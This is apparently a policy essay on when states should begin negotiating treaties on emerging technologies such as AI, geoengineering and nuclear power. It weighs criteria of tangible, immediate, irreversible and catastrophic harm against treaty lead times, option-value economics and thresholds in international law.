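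Good evidence also does not guarantee an effective treaty. Chesterman contrasts ozone with climate change, where the scientific consensus is fairly clear but action remains difficult. Sunstein attributes American opposition to the Kyoto Protocol to estimates that its costs to the United States would far exceed its benefits to the country. Magraw (2008) objects that one cannot meaningfully apply cost-benefit analysis to climate change, and that a much broader set of activities causes climate change than ozone depletion. Even if Magraw is right about the method, governments found it harder to accept limits on most of their energy use than on a few chemicals for which substitutes were being developed.

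### Harm that nobody can count

If "tangible" means that there must be victims, the criterion favours harm that is easy to see and count. A handful of cases was enough to prompt action on vinyl chloride because the cancer it caused was so rare. But if a pollutant raised annual deaths from a heart disease from 100,000 to 150,000, no doctor could say which 50,000 patients it had killed. The European Environment Agency uses smoking and heart disease to make the similar point that a modest increase in risk does great damage when the disease is common.

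Harm with several causes can be hard to prove. The agency notes that after decades of research, most studies of lead still explain only 30 to 40 per cent of the variation in the effects linked to it, and sometimes far less. Studies of such a harm often reach different results, so a manufacturer can usually find one that favours its product. Harm is also harder to prove when it appears long after exposure. DES caused cancer in the daughters of women who had taken it years earlier, and doctors might have missed the connection if the disease had been common.

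Ozone depletion was also a slow, diffuse harm, since nobody can trace a particular skin cancer to a spray can. But people could easily picture skin cancer and a hole in the earth's protective shield, and economists could estimate how many deaths it would cause. There is no accepted way to quantify a gradual loss of privacy or of trust in elections. Requiring companies to report incidents does not solve this, because such a loss may involve no single incident.

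The European Environment Agency's *Understanding and accounting for the costs of inaction* points out that the costs of prevention are usually tangible and short-term and fall on identifiable groups, while the costs of doing nothing are vaguer and come later. A factory owner can tell a minister how many jobs a ban would eliminate next year. Thierer would answer that restrictions also do unseen harm. This is a fair point, but unseen harm is no more tangible than a forecast of future disease. A government that counts it against a treaty should also be willing to count predicted injuries in the treaty's favour.

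## Immediate harm: how soon is soon enough

An immediate harm can be one that will happen soon or one that needs a decision now. Thierer seems to mean the first, since he contrasts "immediate" with harm that is distant or on an unclear timeline. The two meanings coincide when prevention is quick, as when a driver brakes for a child who steps into the road. But when prevention is slow, a decision may be needed long before the harm occurs. If engineers expect a dam to fail in ten years and a replacement takes eight years to build, the owner has only two years to decide.

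If a treaty takes seven years from the first talks to its first effects, and diplomats wait until the harm is a year away, the treaty will come six years too late. Thierer's immediacy criterion suits a domestic regulator who can pull a product off the shelves in a week, but applied to treaties it mostly selects harms that a treaty is too slow to prevent. The exception is recurring harm, which a late treaty can still reduce, unlike a single catastrophe that has already happened. Landmines were already injuring thousands of people a year when governments set out to ban them in 1996, and a ban could still prevent later injuries.

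### The lead-time rule

A more useful criterion compares two lengths of time. States should start work on a treaty when the time left before the harm is no longer than the time they need to negotiate the treaty, ratify it and implement it. If H is the year in which the harm is expected, and N, R and I are the years that negotiation, ratification and implementation take, the latest year to start is

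H − (N + R + I).

If a harm is expected in 2045 and a treaty would take four years to negotiate, three to ratify and five to implement, talks must begin by 2033. The estimate for implementation has to include the time the measures take to work. CFCs, for example, went on destroying ozone long after factories stopped making them.

Forecasters can rarely name a single year. If they expect the harm some time between 2035 and 2060, the latest starting date, which in this example is 12 years earlier, falls anywhere between 2023 and 2048. A government is already late if it plans for 2035 but can wait two decades if it plans for 2060. The early date deserves more weight if the harm would be severe, partly because a state does not have to give anything up in talks until it agrees to be bound. It should therefore need less evidence to start negotiating than to ratify.

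Thierer could defend his version by arguing that distant forecasts are less reliable and that somebody may find a cheaper remedy in the meantime. Both points are true, but the first is a doubt about probability, which his test already covers separately, and the second justifies waiting only until the latest starting date. A more serious problem is that the rule by itself would justify talks about almost any danger, since nobody can prove that an imagined harm is more than twelve years away. The rule can only be used to decide when to start talks on a harm already judged serious and probable enough to deserve a treaty.

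### How long treaties take

The time from first talks to legal force varies a great deal:

| Treaty | Talks began | Text adopted | In force | Years from talks to force |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1980 | 1992 | April 1997 | About 17 |
| Anti-personnel mine ban | October 1996 | September 1997 | March 1999 | About 2½ |
| Minamata Convention on mercury | June 2010 | October 2013 | August 2017 | About 7 |
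| WHO Pandemic Agreement | February 2022 | May 2025, without a key annex | Not yet | At least 5 |

For chemical weapons, the table starts with the working group that states set up in Geneva in 1980, although they had discussed the subject there since the late 1960s. Once the convention entered into force, its parties had ten years to destroy their stocks, with a possible extension of five. The United States missed both deadlines and destroyed its last declared chemical weapon in July 2023, 43 years after the working group began. It had to build special plants to destroy the weapons safely, often against local opposition, and greater diplomatic urgency would not have made that quick.

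The mine ban was fast because Canada invited governments that already wanted a total ban and went ahead without the others. The United States, Russia and China never joined. Their absence may be acceptable for mines, since each country that gives them up makes some people safer. A treaty without them would be much less useful against a danger that any one of the three could create alone.

The Pandemic Agreement shows how slow states can be even after a disaster. They adopted it in May 2025, after more than three years of talks prompted by Covid-19, but only by postponing the hardest question. Free Malaysia Today's *WHO states strike deal to extend talks on pandemic treaty* (2026) explains that they left it to an annex to set out how countries would share dangerous pathogens and receive a share of the resulting vaccines, tests and treatments. Governments missed their May 2026 deadline for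 the annex because rich and poor countries still disagreed. Reuters' *WHO delays pandemic treaty amid pathogen sharing dispute* (2026) reports that the agreement cannot take effect without the annex.

An Ebola epidemic was under way in Congo when negotiators opened their ninth round of talks on the annex to the WHO pandemic agreement in November 2026. Three more rounds are scheduled for January to March, according to Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026), and WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gives May 2027 as the new target. Ratification can begin only after the annex is adopted, as Deutschlandfunk's *Ebola-Epidemie im Kongo* (2026) notes, and the agreement needs 60 ratifications. At the earliest, then, the treaty will come into force more than seven years after the start of the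 pandemic that prompted it.

These figures probably understate the usual delay, because a table of treaties leaves out talks that have not produced one. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014, for example, without agreeing on a treaty.

### Treaty time and AI time

Four years would be a respectable time in which to negotiate a treaty on AI, but it is long by the standards of the technology. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures progress by "time horizon", the length of task that a model can complete half the time, based on how long a skilled person would need. In November 2026, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reported that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months on METR's largely software-based tasks. At that rate, it would double about 13.3 times in four years, growing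 roughly 10,000-fold.

This is a calculation rather than a forecast, and the result depends heavily on the doubling time. METR's earlier estimates of that time were longer. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* update (January 2026) gave 196 days for the period since 2019 and 131 days since 2023.

| Doubling time | Doublings in four years | Growth in task length |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 196 days | 7.5 | About 175 times |
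| 131 days | 11.2 | About 2,300 times |
| 3.6 months | 13.3 | About 10,000 times |

The last figure also gives an answer nobody could check. The best public models in November reached up to 27 hours. Ten thousand times that is 270,000 hours, or about 135 years of full-time work, and METR could hardly time a person on a task that long.

Models also do worse on ordinary work than on METR's tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated how often the company's coding agents completed real research tasks by themselves. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, their success rate rose from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October, so they still failed more than half the time on tasks far shorter than 27 hours. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam uses company data of this kind to argue that extrapolating METR's chart greatly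 overstates what AI can do in practice. He adds that at 80 per cent reliability, rather than 50, the length of task that OpenAI's agents could handle grew much more slowly from June to October than the chart would predict.

Naam is probably right about the level, and his objection is a good reason not to take the factor of 10,000 literally. But the OpenAI data do not show slow progress. In October the agents succeeded on 35 per cent of tasks that take four to eight hours, a higher rate than they managed in March on tasks half as long. Even at the slowest doubling time in the table, the technology would change greatly during a four-year negotiation.

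A longer time horizon shows that AI has become more able, but not when it will cause a particular harm. It still matters for the lead-time rule, because diplomats who define a dangerous system by its abilities in the first year of talks may find by the last year that every cheap product meets the definition. They would need either a way to update the limits without ratifying a new treaty each time or a definition based on the conduct they want to forbid.

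### Imminence in international law

International lawyers have had to decide whether a distant danger can count as imminent. The leading case concerns a 1977 treaty in which Hungary and Czechoslovakia agreed to build a system of dams on the Danube, at Gabčíkovo and Nagymaros. In 1989 Hungary stopped work on its part, and later abandoned it, because it feared damage to wetlands, groundwater and Budapest's drinking water. It argued that a "state of ecological necessity" excused it from the treaty.

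The International Court of Justice accepted in a 1997 judgment that necessity can excuse a state for breaching an international obligation, but only under strict conditions. Among other things, the state must face a "grave and imminent peril" to an essential interest and have no other way to protect it. The judges took "imminent" to mean immediate or proximate, which seems to be Thierer's meaning too. But they added that a peril far in the future might still be imminent once a state has established that it is "certain and inevitable".

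Hungary could not meet that standard. The judges accepted that its environment was an essential interest, but found that most of the dangers were long-term and, more importantly, uncertain. Hungary could instead have put gravel into the river to stop the bed from sinking, or treated river water for Budapest, though this would have cost more. The judges held that Hungary had also helped to bring the situation about, so it could not have relied on necessity in any case. The International Court of Justice's *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros Project (Hungary/Slovakia)* (1997), a press release on the judgment, records the judges' finding that neighbouring Czechoslovakia had also broken the law when it put an alternative scheme into operation on its own territory in 1992.

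The judgment gives only limited support to the case for early treaties. It allows a distant harm to count as imminent only if the harm is nearly certain, and few forecasts about a new technology are that certain. In June 1989, for example, a committee of the Hungarian Academy of Sciences reported that a trustworthy prediction of the ecological effects would need at least five years of monitoring after the Gabčíkovo works were complete.

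But the court was deciding when a state may break a promise to another state. Such an excuse should be hard to get, because the other state loses what it was owed. States that negotiate a new treaty are breaking no promise, and none of them is bound without its consent, so it would be strange to require as much certainty from them. The law has also changed somewhat since 1997. Nagy (2022), in *Buds to Blossom Later*, asks why the court did not apply the precautionary principle in this case, and notes that most concepts of this kind emerged in its later decisions.

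One reading of imminence in the law of self-defence is closer to the lead-time rule. Daniel Bethlehem, a former legal adviser to the British Foreign Office, proposed in 2012 that whether an attack is imminent should depend partly on whether the victim will have another opportunity to act effectively. Britain later adopted this approach. Critics worry that it makes it too easy to use force first. That is a strong objection when the rule governs military strikes, but it is much weaker when the rule only governs when to start talks.

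### Too early, then too late

The lead-time rule gives the latest date to start. It does not guarantee that states can agree on anything by then, and the political scientist Florian Rabitz (2025), in *A theory of international technology regulation*, argues that they usually cannot. The theory builds on the Collingridge dilemma, but explains why even states that want to act early tend to fail. It runs as follows:

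1. While a technology is new, governments do not know what it will do, whether it will work or whether it will pay. They cannot estimate what a treaty would gain or cost them, and they often estimate it differently.
2. A few states have most of the technology. They see mainly its benefits and want light rules, while the others see mainly its risks and want strict ones. States with advanced cyberweapons, for instance, are less keen on controlling them than states without.
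3. Governments therefore settle for something weak, such as a declaration or a set of guidelines.
4. Over time they learn more, and the technology spreads to more countries. Their interests converge, and binding rules become possible.
5. By then, lock-in has set in, and the early guidelines have become part of it. States turn the existing rules into law without changing much of what they require.

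The last step is the most original. On Rabitz's account, soft law, the weak rules that states adopt while they are still learning, limits the strong rules they can adopt later. Abbott and Snidal had seen soft law as a way for states to learn before they commit themselves. In a summary for general readers, Rabitz concludes that it will quite often be "too early or too late" for good solutions. If that is right, states may be unable to agree on a strong treaty until after the date by which they needed to start one.

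Rabitz uses synthetic biology, the design or re-engineering of living things, as an example of a technology at the early stage. A handful of industrialised countries and China do most of the research. Poorer countries want access to the technology or protection from its risks, while the United States has resisted rules that would burden its companies or weaken their intellectual property. The results so far include WHO guidelines on genetically modified mosquitoes and a series of decisions under the biodiversity convention, none of them binding.

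### Chernobyl and the nuclear safety conventions

Nuclear power is the late-stage example. By the 1980s many countries had reactors and understood their dangers fairly well, but most of the international safety rules were voluntary. On 26 April 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine. The Soviet government did not acknowledge the accident publicly until two days later, after workers at a Swedish power station had detected the fallout.

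On 26 September, five months after the explosion, states adopted two conventions at the International Atomic Energy Agency, faster than almost any other treaties on record. One requires a state to notify others of an accident that could affect them, and it came into force the following month. The other sets out how states can ask for help. A state that receives a request only has to say promptly whether it can help.

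Neither convention makes an accident less likely. The Convention on Nuclear Safety is meant to do that, but it came only in 1994 and is weak. Its parties report on their own safety and review one another's reports, but the convention provides for no reactor inspections and no penalties if reactors are unsafe. A state that cannot upgrade a dangerous plant should close it as soon as "practically possible", and may consider its energy needs when deciding the timing. Rabitz notes that the convention largely turned existing non-binding standards into law. After the Fukushima accident of 2011, Switzerland proposed an amendment with stricter design requirements. In 2015 the parties instead adopted a declaration with no legal force.

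Rabitz takes the fact that even Chernobyl produced only small changes as evidence of lock-in. This evidence is suggestive, but a simpler explanation is that governments dislike letting foreigners inspect their power stations. They might have refused strong oversight in 1960 as firmly as they did in 1994. Rabitz's claim that they would have done better without lock-in is counterfactual.

The episode also qualifies the figures on how long treaties take, because a frightening event can cut the negotiating time from years to months, at least for duties that place little burden on states. The negotiators could also start from voluntary guidelines that the agency had published on emergency assistance in 1984 and on reporting accidents in 1985. Those guidelines may have limited what the conventions said, as Rabitz argues, but they made it possible to reach agreement in five months. Early talks that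 fail to produce a treaty can therefore shorten the lead time for a later one.

### What would count against the theory

Rabitz does not say what evidence would refute the theory, but its logic suggests two kinds. One is a strong, binding treaty on a technology that is still new and in few hands. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 comes close. It banned nuclear weapons in orbit and national claims to the Moon ten years after the first satellite, when the United States and the Soviet Union had nearly all the relevant technology. Concentration may have made agreement easier, since only two governments really had to be persuaded. Rabitz could reply that the treaty repeated principles the UN General Assembly had already endorsed, and that neither power badly wanted the weapons it gave up.

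The other kind of evidence is a late treaty that changes what the rules require. The clearest example is the Chemical Weapons Convention, which applied to a technology that armies had used since 1915. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 had prohibited the use of chemical weapons but not their possession. The convention also banned possession, ordered the destruction of existing stocks and opened private chemical plants to inspection. The Montreal Protocol, too, went well beyond earlier rules in the cuts it imposed on a mature industry.

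Rabitz allows for exceptions. States can trade concessions on unrelated subjects, a well-designed treaty can overcome some of the obstacles, and some technologies are easier to regulate than others. These exceptions are reasonable, but together they could explain away almost any success. The theory is more plausible as a claim about what usually happens, and two cases chosen to illustrate it cannot establish that. A proper test would take many technologies, date the first serious warning and each later agreement, and count how often a binding rule did more than restate a voluntary one.

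## Irreversible harm: the value of waiting

The lead-time rule covers when to start talks, but not whether a technology should go into use while governments are still learning about it. Waiting delays the benefits, but it can be worthwhile if governments will know more in a few years and could not correct a mistake they made today. Economists worked out this argument in the 1970s, and it gives the irreversibility criterion a firmer basis than Thierer does.

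### Option value

*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) considers the development of wild land whose future value is uncertain. Nobody can restore a virgin redwood forest after it is cleared, but an owner who leaves it standing can still fell it in twenty years. By then, people may know whether they value the forest more than the timber. Clearing it now gives up the chance to act on that knowledge, and a developer should count that loss as a cost. Option value is the value of keeping a choice open until more is known.

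Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, reached a similar result with the example of a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. Planners who replace every uncertain quantity with its average will choose the irreversible course too often. The case for waiting holds even for risk-neutral planners, who care only about the average result.

Suppose, for example, that deploying a technology now earns 10. In the next period, it has an 80% chance of earning 40 and a 20% chance of losing 100, for an expected value of 0.8 × 40 − 0.2 × 100 = 12.

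| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deploy now, with no way to undo it | 10 + 12 | 22 |
| Wait, learn which outcome is coming, then decide | 0.8 × 40 | 32 |
| Deploy now, and withdraw in time if the news is bad | 10 + 0.8 × 40 | 42 |
| Wait, learn nothing, then deploy | 12 | 12 |

If nobody can undo the deployment, waiting is better by 10, because it gives up the first period's earnings of 10 but avoids a one-in-five chance of losing 100, an expected loss of 20. If the owner can withdraw the technology in time, there is no reason to wait. Even when deployment is irreversible, waiting is justified only if the extra period brings information. Otherwise it just gives up the 10.

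At 20 per cent, the harm is not "highly probable", so this technology would not meet Thierer's test. But with these payoffs, waiting is the better choice whenever the chance of harm is above 10 per cent.

Waiting can be worthwhile even if the knowledge it yields is imperfect. Suppose tests during the waiting period never raise a false alarm but miss some dangers. Waiting is worth 12 if they catch none and 32 if they catch all, so it beats immediate deployment only if the tests would catch a danger more than half the time. A government that asks for a delay should be able to say what it expects to learn and how.

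Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2005) found in *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* that this result holds more widely than economists had generally recognised, though it can fail if people are very unwilling to accept less now in exchange for more later.

### Sunstein's principle

In *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, Sunstein (2006) turned option value into a rule for regulators, the Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle, and set out a separate principle for catastrophic harm. Under the irreversible harm principle, regulators who face an irreversible harm of unknown size and likelihood should be willing to spend money, accept a delay or require a more expensive design to keep the option of preventing it later. Unlike Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, this approach gives some idea of how much precaution is justified. In the example above, a regulator should be willing to give up at most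 20 of first-period earnings to keep the choice open.

One objection, which Sunstein (2008) himself raises in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, is that everything is irreversible in some sense. A person who plays tennis this afternoon can never spend the same afternoon at work. If a government delays an oil project in Alaska for five years, people cannot use that oil during those years. The losses from delay can be much more serious. If a regulator holds back a medicine that works, some patients will die before it arrives.

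Sunstein argues that irreversibility matters only when the loss is also serious. Losing a wisdom tooth is permanent, for example, but too minor to justify special precautions. When environmentalists call a harm irreversible, they mean a large change for the worse that is permanent or nearly so. Reversibility is also a matter of degree, because people can restore many damaged places if they pay enough.

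He adds that people use the word for two different concerns. One, the economists' concern, is the loss of options, which supports paying a premium for flexibility. The other is the loss of something unique, such as a species, which need not be infinitely valuable but has no real substitute. This second concern explains why extinction seems worse than an equally expensive flood, but it does not determine how much a regulator should spend.

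Still, acting and not acting can both cause serious and permanent losses, and Sunstein accepts that they often do. The American judge Richard Posner argued that modest cuts in greenhouse gases would give countries the option of stopping global warming more cheaply later. But a country that closes its coal plants cannot recover the money it spent on them, and it may turn to nuclear power, which has irreversible dangers too. Some economists have used option theory to argue for smaller cuts. Sunstein concludes that the right choice depends on the likelihood and size of the losses on each side.

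This is a sensible answer, but it means irreversibility alone cannot settle a case. A treaty's supporters have to compare the permanent losses from using a technology with the permanent losses from holding it back. They can reduce the second kind by making the restriction easier to undo. For example, a moratorium that lapses after five years unless states renew it gives up far less than a permanent ban.

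### A model of gradual adoption

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, applied this reasoning to a technology that every part of the economy can use. In their model, each sector chooses between an old technology and a new one whose productivity grows faster. The important assumptions are about what could go wrong:

- The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, which the model calls a disaster. Nobody knows at the start whether there will be one. If there is, it comes at a random time.
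- Once it comes, each sector that uses the new technology suffers damage in proportion to the technology's productivity. An AI system that writes better prose, for instance, can also produce more effective disinformation.
- Some sectors can then go back to the old technology, but others are stuck. Schools might be unable to get rid of language models even after it became clear that the models harmed learning.
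- Society learns simply as time passes. Each year without a disaster makes it less likely that one is coming, however many sectors have adopted the technology.

If the damage would exceed the new technology's output, a sector should adopt it only when

αQ_N − Q_O > μλη × [Q_O/(ρ − g_O) + (δ − α)Q_N/(ρ − g_N)].

The left side is the extra output from switching today. Q_N and Q_O are the quality of the new and old technologies, and α measures how well the new one suits the sector. On the right, μ is the current probability that a disaster is coming at all, λ is the rate at which it would arrive, and η is the chance that the sector could not switch back. The bracketed term is what a sector that could not switch back would lose from the disaster onward. In it, δ measures the damage, ρ is the rate at which society discounts the future, and g_N and g_O are the growth rates of the two technologies.

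If every sector could switch back, η would be zero and the right side would disappear. Each sector should then adopt the new technology as soon as it produces more than the old one, because irreversible damage is the only reason for caution in the model.

When such damage is possible, adoption should be gradual, starting with the least dangerous sectors and spreading to the others at an increasing pace as society grows more confident. Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate this with an example in which the initial chance of disaster is 20 per cent, a disaster that is coming takes 20 years on average to arrive, and a sector has a 50 per cent chance of getting stuck with the technology. The chance of disaster then falls to about 8 per cent after 20 years without one and 3 per cent after 40.

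In this illustration, the old technology grows at 2 per cent a year. Full adoption of the new one should take about 40 years if it grows at 2.6 per cent a year, and almost 60 if it grows at 3.8 per cent. The formula also implies that the first sectors should switch after about 18 years at the lower growth rate and 9 at the higher one. A faster-growing technology should therefore start to spread sooner but take longer to reach the most dangerous uses. Its potential damage also grows faster, and a short delay matters less when most of the benefits lie far in the future.

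These figures are not a timetable for AI. The 20 per cent is double the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, and Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge huge uncertainty about the right values. The illustration also starts with the two technologies equally productive, so society gives up very little in the first years of delay. A technology that was already much better than the old one would be worth adopting earlier.

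The model gives a stronger reason to regulate particular uses. Firms bear only part of the damage they cause, so they adopt the technology too early, and sometimes in the wrong sectors first. A social media company, for example, might profit from disinformation that is disastrous for democracy. A uniform tax on the technology would slow adoption in every sector but could not change the order. Delaying adoption only in the most harmful sectors until the risk has fallen can be better than no regulation, even if the government cannot set a separate tax for each sector. States have usually made treaties in a similar way, by restricting particular uses of a technology.

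But the model has one planner who decides for the whole economy, and the world has no such planner. A country that waits alone gives up the benefits and may still suffer harm from abroad.

### When waiting is the wrong choice

Part of the result depends on how large the damage is and whether it grows with the technology's abilities. If the damage is smaller than the new technology's output, a faster-growing technology should spread faster, though still gradually. In an appendix to their 2023 draft, Acemoglu and Lensman found that faster growth also favours faster adoption if the damage stays fixed as the technology improves. They add that regulation might prevent misuse directly, and then faster adoption could again be best.

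Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, raises a more basic objection, that the model lets society discover harms without using the technology. He assumes instead that harms appear only in use, and that wider use makes them easier to detect. If people can reverse adoption, it is then often best to adopt fully at once. This can be right even for a planner who expects the technology to do slightly more harm than good, because a brief trial does little damage and shows whether that expectation is correct.

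If adoption is irreversible, the answer depends on the planner's initial view. A planner who would otherwise adopt everything should hold some back, while one who would otherwise refuse may want to adopt a little to learn. Gans's assumption also changes the worked example. Suppose that a share x of the technology goes into use now and cannot be withdrawn, and that the chance of discovering a real danger in time to stop the rest is also x. The expected value is then 12 + 30x − 20x², which peaks at 23.25 when x is three-quarters, compared with 22 for deploying everything and 12 for deploying nothing.

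The right assumption depends on the technology. Gans accepts that laboratory tests work well for medicines and building materials. They work less well when people change their behaviour in response to the product, as they might with a new social media algorithm that looked harmless in a short trial. Learning from use also doesn't help if the first failure would leave no chance to try again, which was Bostrom's argument against trial and error.

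Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, propose a compromise. A regulator would decide whether an AI system can go straight to the public or must go through a controlled trial. If a trial were required, the regulator would use the results to decide whether to release or withdraw the system. This approach is attractive as long as the trial itself is reversible. A company can switch off a test version of a chatbot, but nobody could recall mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of life's usual molecules, once they had spread.

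### Cooling the planet with aerosols

Stratospheric aerosol injection is a harder case, because stopping it may be more dangerous than starting it. Aircraft would spray sulphur dioxide or a similar substance into the upper atmosphere, where it would form tiny particles that reflect sunlight. Volcanoes have shown that this works, as when the 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo cooled the planet by roughly half a degree Celsius for a year or two. Martin and Moore (2025), in *Geoengineering Wars and Atmospheric Governance*, judge that many countries could run such a programme, at a tiny fraction of the cost of other responses to climate change. The possible side effects include disrupted monsoons and damage to the ozone layer.

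The technique may be hard to reverse safely, even though the particles fall out of the stratosphere within a couple of years, because they only mask the warming while greenhouse gases continue to build up. A programme that offsets 0.2 degrees of warming per decade would be hiding a full degree after fifty years. If the flights then stopped, most of that degree could arrive within a decade or two, leaving far less time for people, crops and wildlife to adapt. Scientists call this a termination shock. Sulyok notes in *Can International Law Limit Our Technological Imagination?* that a programme might have to continue for centuries to sustain its cooling effect.

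How reversible the technology is therefore depends on how long people have used it and how much they have cut emissions. A government could stop after one year with little harm, but after fifty years of rising emissions the only safe way to stop might be over many decades. The climate researchers Andy Parker and Peter Irvine argued in 2018 that people may exaggerate the risk of a sudden stop, because other states would have some months to restart the flights before much warming returned. Their argument is reassuring about a technical failure or an attack on one airbase, but less so about a world war or a dispute in which powerful states want the flights to end.

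Waiting causes irreversible losses too, even though option value seems to support delay. As the planet warms, species will go extinct and people will die. Martin and Moore cite an estimate that heat killed more than 61,000 people in Europe in the summer of 2022.

It is also unclear how much researchers would learn by waiting. Models and small experiments can show how the particles form and how they affect ozone. But the climate scientist Alan Robock and colleagues argued in 2010 that nobody could properly test the effect on the climate without nearly full deployment, because natural weather variation would hide the results of a small trial. If so, researchers could learn the most important facts only after deployment had begun, and it would become harder to reverse as they learned them.

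Governments and universities could have learned more about solar geoengineering without deploying it. Organisers cancelled a British outdoor experiment in 2012 over a conflict of interest, and a later one at Harvard University ended after disagreement about how to oversee it. In February 2024 Switzerland proposed further work on the subject at the UN Environment Assembly, but withdrew the proposal after African countries objected. The European Commission's scientific advisers recommended an EU-wide moratorium that December.

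Option value supports a moratorium on deployment if research continues. If research stops too, states are mostly postponing the decision. Opponents of research reply that even the prospect of a cheap remedy could weaken efforts to cut emissions. This is a real drawback, because higher emissions would also make a later termination shock worse.

No treaty deals specifically with aerosol injection. Several existing rules cover parts of it:

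- The Environmental Modification Convention of 1977 bans hostile uses of such techniques if their effects are widespread, long-lasting or severe. It leaves peaceful uses alone.
- In 2010 the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity asked governments not to carry out geoengineering that may affect biodiversity until there is an adequate scientific basis for it. They made an exception for small studies. The decision is not binding, and the United States is not a party to the convention.
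- The Vienna Convention on the ozone layer requires its parties to act against activities likely to damage ozone, but the Montreal Protocol sets no limit on sulphur dioxide.
- Customary international law, which binds states even without a treaty, requires every state to take reasonable care that activities on its territory do not cause significant environmental harm in other states.

Sulyok argues that this last duty already limits what states may do, and that a state can breach it by creating a foreseeable risk, even before any damage occurs. In July 2025 the International Court of Justice advised that the duty to prevent significant environmental harm applies to the climate system, although it was asked about greenhouse gas emissions, not aerosols. Martin and Moore think existing law would only weakly constrain a state determined to act alone. Both views can be right, because a country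 that suffered a drought might have a good legal claim in principle but would struggle to prove that another state's aerosols had caused it, or to find a court with power to hear the case.

Martin and Moore want a dedicated treaty, which states could start negotiating under either the UN climate convention or the Montreal Protocol. They fear that without one, states might use force against a programme they considered a security threat. If the programme had been running for decades, a successful attack could cause the termination shock. A treaty that simply banned the flights at that stage could do the same, so once large-scale use has begun, any treaty would have to provide for phasing it out slowly and maintaining it in the meantime.

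## Catastrophic harm: how large is large enough

Thierer contrasts "catastrophic" with "mundane or trivial", but most serious harms lie between the two. Treaties have had to be more exact. The Environmental Modification Convention, or ENMOD, which the UN General Assembly approved in December 1976, bans hostile techniques only if their effects are "widespread, long-lasting or severe". Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty on the conduct of war, bans methods of warfare that armies intend or can expect to cause "widespread, long-term and severe" damage to the natural environment. The Protocol's bar is far higher, despite the similar wording.

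### One conjunction

ENMOD's negotiators agreed on a definition for each of their terms, and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) lists these in its factsheet *1976 Convention on the Prohibition of Military or Any Hostile Use* (2026). The Protocol's drafters left their terms undefined, but *The protection of the natural environment under international humanitarian law* (2023), by the ICRC legal advisers Obregón Gieseken and Murphy, explains how the ICRC now interprets them.

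| Term | ENMOD (any one is enough) | Additional Protocol I (all three required) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Widespread | Several hundred square kilometres | The ICRC suggests the same area |
| Long-lasting or long-term | Months, or about a season | Years, possibly ten to thirty |
| Severe | Serious or significant disruption or harm to human life, resources or other assets | Large-scale damage to an ecosystem, or to people's health or survival |

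Suppose that one harmful incident in ten is widespread, one in ten is long-lasting and one in ten is severe, and that the three properties are independent. Out of 1,000 incidents, 271 would have at least one of the properties, and only one would have all three. In practice the properties tend to occur together, so the two numbers would be closer. The same arithmetic applies to Thierer's test, which he has written both with "or" and with "and". With five such properties, about 410 incidents in 1,000 would meet the "or" version, and one in 100,000 would meet the "and" version.

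The Protocol sets a very high threshold for harm. Jarose notes in *A Sleeping Giant?* that the drafting records put even the First World War's battlefield destruction in France outside the prohibition. Some of that land is still closed to the public because of unexploded shells and poisoned soil. Obregón Gieseken and Murphy argue that armies must take account of what scientists have since learned about lasting contamination, so damage that once fell short could qualify today.

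The bar is this high because the Protocol's ban is absolute and covers every method of warfare. An army cannot excuse the damage by pointing to its military advantage. If the Protocol used ENMOD's definitions, it could prohibit many ordinary battles. ENMOD restricts much less, covering only the deliberate manipulation of natural processes, for hostile purposes, that damages another party to the treaty.

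The Gulf War of 1991 shows how much those other conditions matter. Iraqi forces set fire to hundreds of Kuwaiti oil wells, and soot fell on roughly 8,000 square kilometres. The damage was easily large enough to meet ENMOD's threshold. But one legal scholar cited by Jarose concluded that the treaty did not cover the fires, because Iraq was not trying to manipulate the earth's natural processes. On the usual narrow reading, ENMOD applies mainly to artificial earthquakes, storms and similar events, which no state has developed as weapons, and critics call it a "toothless tiger". Jarose argues for a broader reading that would include burning and poisoning.

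Some states wanted no size requirement and tried to remove the three terms during the original talks and again at review conferences. They never won consensus, according to the UN disarmament office's page *Convention on the Prohibition of Military or Any Other Hostile Use*.

How large a harm must be to justify a treaty depends partly on how much the treaty would forbid. A low bar is reasonable for a ban on one narrow use with little civilian value, but a ban on a whole technology would need a much higher one.

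### Significant harm and reasonable care

The International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities, with commentaries* (2001) set a still lower bar. They cover lawful activities, such as running a chemical plant, that carry any risk of "significant" physical harm to another state. The Commission, a UN body that drafts and codifies international law, explains that significant harm is more than detectable but need not be serious or substantial. It must have a real and objectively measurable detrimental effect on something like health, property or farming.

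The articles combine the size of a harm with its probability. They cover a high chance of significant harm and a low chance of disastrous harm, but not a very low chance of harm that is merely significant. A factory that will almost certainly kill the fish in a shared river would qualify, as would a reactor with a small chance of a meltdown. Neither would pass Thierer's test, because the loss of the fish is not catastrophic and the meltdown is not highly probable.

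The threshold can be this low because crossing it triggers a duty of due diligence, not a ban. The state must take all appropriate measures to prevent the harm or at least minimise the risk. It has to find out which activities on its territory are dangerous, pass suitable laws and enforce them. It must also consult the states that the activity might harm, although they cannot veto it.

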